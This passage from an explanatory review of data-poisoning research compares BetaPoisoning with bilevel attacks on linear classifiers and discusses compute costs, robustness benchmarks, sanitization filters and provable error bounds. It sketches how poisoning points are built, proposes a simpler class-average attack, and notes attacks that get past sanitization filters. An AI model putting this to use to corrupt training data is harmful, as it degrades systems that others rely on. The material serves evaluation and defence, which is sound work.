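The matrix to invert on the right has only $n$ rows. On CIFAR-10, $n$ was at most 375, counting the poison, so the attacker could invert a matrix of that size instead of one with 3,072 rows. This would cut the work of inversion by a factor of about 550, although the other multiplications would make the overall saving smaller. The offset requires only a small correction. On MNIST, with up to 500 training images and 784 features, the gain would be slight. The attacker could therefore avoid much of the extra computation that CIFAR-10 requires compared with MNIST.

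Muñoz-González and colleagues had already described two other ways to avoid the inversion, conjugate gradient descent and back-gradient optimization. Cinà and colleagues discuss the second in their review of earlier work, but they timed neither, so the ratio of 2,643 compares BetaPoisoning with one slow way of solving the bilevel problem. A better implementation would probably still be slower than BetaPoisoning, because it has to retrain the model repeatedly, but the gap could be much smaller.

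The timings also leave out random label flipping, which requires almost no computation. BetaPoisoning is slower than label flipping, so it is worth using only if it does more damage. When Cinà and colleagues discuss the two-class results, they compare its damage only with that of the bilevel attacks.

### Prototypes and the class average

Cinà and colleagues varied the number of prototypes in BetaPoisoning from 2 to 30 while poisoning linear SVMs with $C = 1$ and a budget of 15%. They used 4 vs 0 from MNIST and frog vs ship from CIFAR-10. More prototypes generally made the attack stronger. Fifteen were enough on MNIST, while 30 worked best on CIFAR-10.

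Cinà and colleagues infer from these small numbers that the method would probably remain practical with many more features. That is plausible in terms of computation, but 30 was the largest number they tried, so the best number for CIFAR-10 could be higher. They also measured accuracy in this test on the surrogate images the attacker had used to build the poison, rather than on the separate test images.

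More prototypes might help because they let the attacker get nearer to the class average, which is where Gulciftci and Gursoy later found the finished points. If a typical example of the target class lies at a distance $\sigma$ from the class average, the plain average of $k$ randomly drawn examples typically lies at a distance of about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. This is 71% of $\sigma$ with 2 prototypes, 26% with 15, and 18% with 30. Adjusting the coefficients can bring the mixture closer still.

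This suggests an even simpler attack, which Cinà and colleagues did not try. The attacker would average the surrogate examples and add copies of that average with the wrong label. This would need no prototypes, density estimate or gradient ascent. Identical copies might do less damage than BetaPoisoning's slightly different points, because a classifier that fits one copy fits them all. The attacker could vary them by averaging a different random half of the surrogate examples each time. If these averages did as much damage as BetaPoisoning's points, BetaPoisoning's own optimization would be unnecessary too.

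## What a cheap attack can show about robustness

A successful poisoning attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. The damage BetaPoisoning does is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case, as it is for bilevel attacks.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of clean inputs wrong, and an attacker may add poisoning points equal to 3% of the clean training data. BetaPoisoning raises the error to 10%, and a bilevel attack raises it to 12%. The worst case is then at least 12%. (Even that figure is approximate. With 1,000 test images, its standard error is about one percentage point.)

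Whether the bilevel attack was worth running depends on how much error the developer can tolerate. If the limit is 5%, BetaPoisoning alone shows that the model fails. If it is 11%, only the bilevel attack does. If it is 20%, the model passes both tests but may still be unsafe.

Comparing models is harder. Suppose BetaPoisoning raises a second classifier's error only to 6%, less than the first's. The second classifier's worst-case error could still be 30%. Both results are lower bounds, so they don't show which classifier has the higher worst-case error. A benchmark that ranks models by their resistance to one attack that takes little compute may therefore put them in the wrong order.

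### Testing widely

In his doctoral thesis, Cinà gives two reasons for reducing the computation that poisoning requires. An attack that needs too much computation is not a serious threat to large systems, so researchers need to know how much it requires to judge the danger. A robustness benchmark also has to run many attacks in a reasonable time, even as models and datasets grow.

Suppose a tester attacks logistic regression five times on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and every run takes as long as the average for frogs and ships at $C = 1$ in the 2021 timings. The bilevel attack would take about 44 days and BetaPoisoning about 33 minutes. Against SVMs, however, the bilevel attack would take only about seven hours, so a tester could run it overnight.

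Cinà concludes in the thesis that poisoning can scale in specific circumstances, such as attacks on linear classifiers, but not in more challenging ones. Cinà lists three cases that need more research before attacks that take little computation can support a security benchmark: larger models, attackers with limited knowledge, and victims who inspect their data.

The best evidence for testing widely comes from Suya and colleagues, who tested four other attacks. For each of seven datasets, the table gives the largest increase in a linear SVM's error that any of the four caused with poisoning points equal to 3% of the clean training data. The last two columns compare the gap between the class averages with the spread within the classes and with the width of the permitted range, all measured along the clean classifier's weight vector.

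| Data | Clean error (%) | Increase (points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ permitted range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 vs 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data on income) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
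| Enron without 3% of emails near the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The four attacks usually did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied between datasets, with the largest increase about 14 times the smallest. A tester with limited time may therefore learn more by running one attack on many datasets than by running a slightly stronger attack on a few. This supports using attacks that need little computation, provided that BetaPoisoning's damage varies between datasets in the same way, which nobody has shown. The similar results also don't prove that the four attacks came close to the worst case, since all four could have missed it.

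The table also shows that a few pairs of classes can establish little about robustness. Poisoning raised the error on 4 vs 9 more than twice as much as on 6 vs 9, although both pairs come from the same digit dataset. The 2021 comparison with bilevel attacks used only four pairs, two of them chosen for their high clean accuracy. But clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The filtered Enron data had the lowest clean error in the table and the largest increase under poisoning, while Adult had by far the highest clean error and one of the smallest increases.

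Suya and colleagues criticize several earlier studies, including the 2019 paper by Demontis and colleagues, for testing attacks on very small datasets and not comparing them with competing methods. "The Hammer and the Nut" compares BetaPoisoning with competing methods, but its training sets are as small as those in some of the earlier studies.

### Why some data resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues explain much of the variation with their theorem about two bell-curve classes on a line. Suppose the classes are equally common, each has standard deviation $\sigma$, and their averages are a distance $d$ apart. The clean error rate is then $\Phi(-d/(2\sigma))$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

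The best possible attack has one of two effects. If the attacker can reverse the classifier so that it swaps the two classes, the error rises to $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$, which is one minus the clean error. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the boundary by some distance $s$, and the error becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi\!\left(\frac{2s-d}{2\sigma}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2s-d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

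If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the clean error is 2.3%, and shifting the boundary by one standard deviation raises it to 8.0%. If they are seven apart, the same shift raises the error from 0.02% to only 0.3%. (In the theorem, the data and the poisoning budget determine how far the boundary can move.)

Reversing the classifier is also harder when the classes are far apart, because a reversed classifier has a large loss on the clean data. A wide permitted range makes reversal easier because the attacker can use more distant points. Linear classifiers can therefore resist even optimal poisoning when the classes are well separated, their spread is low and the permitted range is small.

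The theorem covers only this simplified case. For real data, Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation between these measures and the damage. Adult fits the pattern less well than the table suggests, because its measures match the small increase in error only when computed on test examples that the clean classifier gets right.

Robustness also depends on how the developer represents the data. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks instead of raw pixels. Deeper networks and longer training separated the classes better, and poisoning then did less damage. The correlation between the increase in error and each of the two ratios was $-0.98$. Tests on raw pixels, like those in the 2021 paper, may therefore give the wrong impression of how robust a linear classifier is when it uses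 learned features from the same pictures.

### Non-linear models

Gürsoy and colleagues also tried BetaPoisoning on neural networks and found it ineffective, even with their added density estimates and distance measures. Their results imply that the attack weakens as models become more complex and less linear.

This is probably because a neural network can bend its boundary to enclose the mislabelled points near a class average in a small pocket, without changing its predictions for the rest of the class. Few genuine images would fall into the pocket, because in high dimensions most examples are far from their class average, even though the smooth density estimate peaks near it. A linear classifier has to tilt its whole boundary to fit the same points, which can change its predictions for many other inputs.

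These results show that a tester who used only BetaPoisoning on a neural network could be falsely reassured, because the network may still be vulnerable to other poisoning attacks. A tester also cannot estimate the damage to a neural network from the damage to a linear classifier. BetaPoisoning does not use the victim's model, so points that harm the linear classifier may barely affect the network.

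### Filtering the training data

A developer may also remove suspicious examples before training, which researchers call data sanitization. Cinà explains that poisoning points have to differ from the rest of the data to have an effect, so a filter can look for outliers. BetaPoisoning's points resemble ordinary members of the target class, but a filter might still find them because they carry another class's label and bunch together near the target class's average.

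Gulciftci and Gursoy used these two properties to design filters. Their nearest-neighbour filter measures the average distance from each training example to the closest 10% of the dataset, and flags the example if that distance is below a threshold. Their mean-distance filter flags any example of the other class that is too close to the target class's mean. The poisoning points don't distort this mean, because they carry the other class's label.

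They tested the filters on MNIST (4 vs 6) and CIFAR-10 (airplanes vs ships), running each experiment five times with a poisoning budget of 20%. On both datasets, both filters scored a perfect 1.0 for accuracy, precision (the share of flagged examples that are poison), recall (the share of the poison that the filter flags) and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

In preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the nearest-neighbour filter caught 96.6% of the poison without flagging any genuine examples. The mean-distance filter had a precision and recall of 98.3%. Both filters classified 99.4% of all examples correctly.

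These scores come from the thresholds that gave the best accuracy, which Gulciftci and Gursoy could find only by knowing which examples were poison. A real defender would not know this. The filters missed poison when the threshold was too low and removed genuine examples when it was too high. But the strong results don't depend entirely on this tuning, because a third filter, which groups examples by distance and needs no threshold, caught all the poison on both datasets, with a precision of 1.0 on MNIST and 0.952 on CIFAR-10.

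The large poisoning budget may also have helped the nearest-neighbour filter. When a fifth of the dataset is poison, the closest 10% of examples to a poisoning point can all be poison. With a budget of 5%, at least half of those examples would be genuine and probably farther away. The mean-distance filter avoids this problem, but the defender has to know which class the attacker targeted or check both.

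Gulciftci and Gursoy left testing attacks designed to evade their filters to future work. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that optimized attacks could remain effective despite data sanitization. When Suya and colleagues tried two existing filters on the vulnerable Enron data, poisoning still raised the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without the filters. A developer who tests a filtered system only with BetaPoisoning could therefore see no damage even though another attack can break the system.

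### Upper bounds and guarantees

To show that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, a level of error that no attack within stated limits can exceed. Suya and colleagues prove one for linear classifiers. Training on the poisoned data selects the classifier with the lowest total loss, so this total cannot be higher than the clean classifier's loss on the same data. With hinge loss, every error costs at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed the average loss. Leaving regularization aside, these two facts give

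$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L_c + \epsilon\,(1 + S)$$

$L_c$ is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data, and $\epsilon$ is the ratio of poisoning points to clean training points. $S$ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores the clean classifier gives anywhere in the permitted range.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose that $L_c = 0.02$ and $S = 10$. The bound is $0.02 + 0.03 \times 11 = 0.35$, so the worst case lies between 12% and 35%. The 35% limit holds for any attack, including BetaPoisoning, bilevel attacks and methods not yet invented, as long as the attacker stays within the budget and the permitted range. But if $S$ were 40, the bound would be 125%, which is useless.

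The bound also assumes unlimited data, so a finite training set adds some sampling error. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict how much an optimal attack would raise the error, and they suggest tightening the bound as future work.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025, for the AAAI 2026 conference), Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues study a different kind of robustness. Their attacker changes the labels of existing training examples to control the model's answer for one test point. For example, a loan applicant might want the model to approve their application.

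Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of training labels, $r$, that must be changed before some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the attacker's label. They prove that deciding whether $r$ is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every dataset. They therefore calculate bounds on $r$.

For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count its errors on the original data. If the classifier gives the test point the attacker's label, the count is at least $r$. For the lower bound, they split the dataset into small parts, find the exact minimum number of errors for each part and add up these minimums. The best classifier for the whole dataset makes at least that many errors on each part, so the sum cannot exceed $r$.

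Gupta and colleagues calculated these bounds for 15 datasets. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. For one handwritten 0, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough for some linear classifier to classify it as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker, and on 11 of the datasets they averaged less than one label, which guarantees almost nothing. For census data with 80,136 training examples, the average lower bound was 87 labels and the average upper bound was 2,542.

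Even exact values of $r$ would not fully describe what happens in training, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's learning algorithm may choose a different one. On the handwritten digits, changing the labels identified by the upper-bound method produced the result the attacker wanted only 17% of the time.

The lower bound also holds only for victims whose classifiers fit every training label. If no flat boundary separates the original data, every linear classifier gets some labels wrong. In that case, $r$ is above zero even for a test point that receives the attacker's label without poisoning.

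An availability attacker cares about total error, which $r$ does not measure. Suppose each of 1,000 test points would change class after ten label changes, but each point needs a different ten. An attacker who can change ten labels could target any one of these points, yet might raise the overall error by only 0.1 percentage points. BetaPoisoning adds new examples instead of relabelling existing ones, so even a high $r$ for every test point would not guarantee safety against it.
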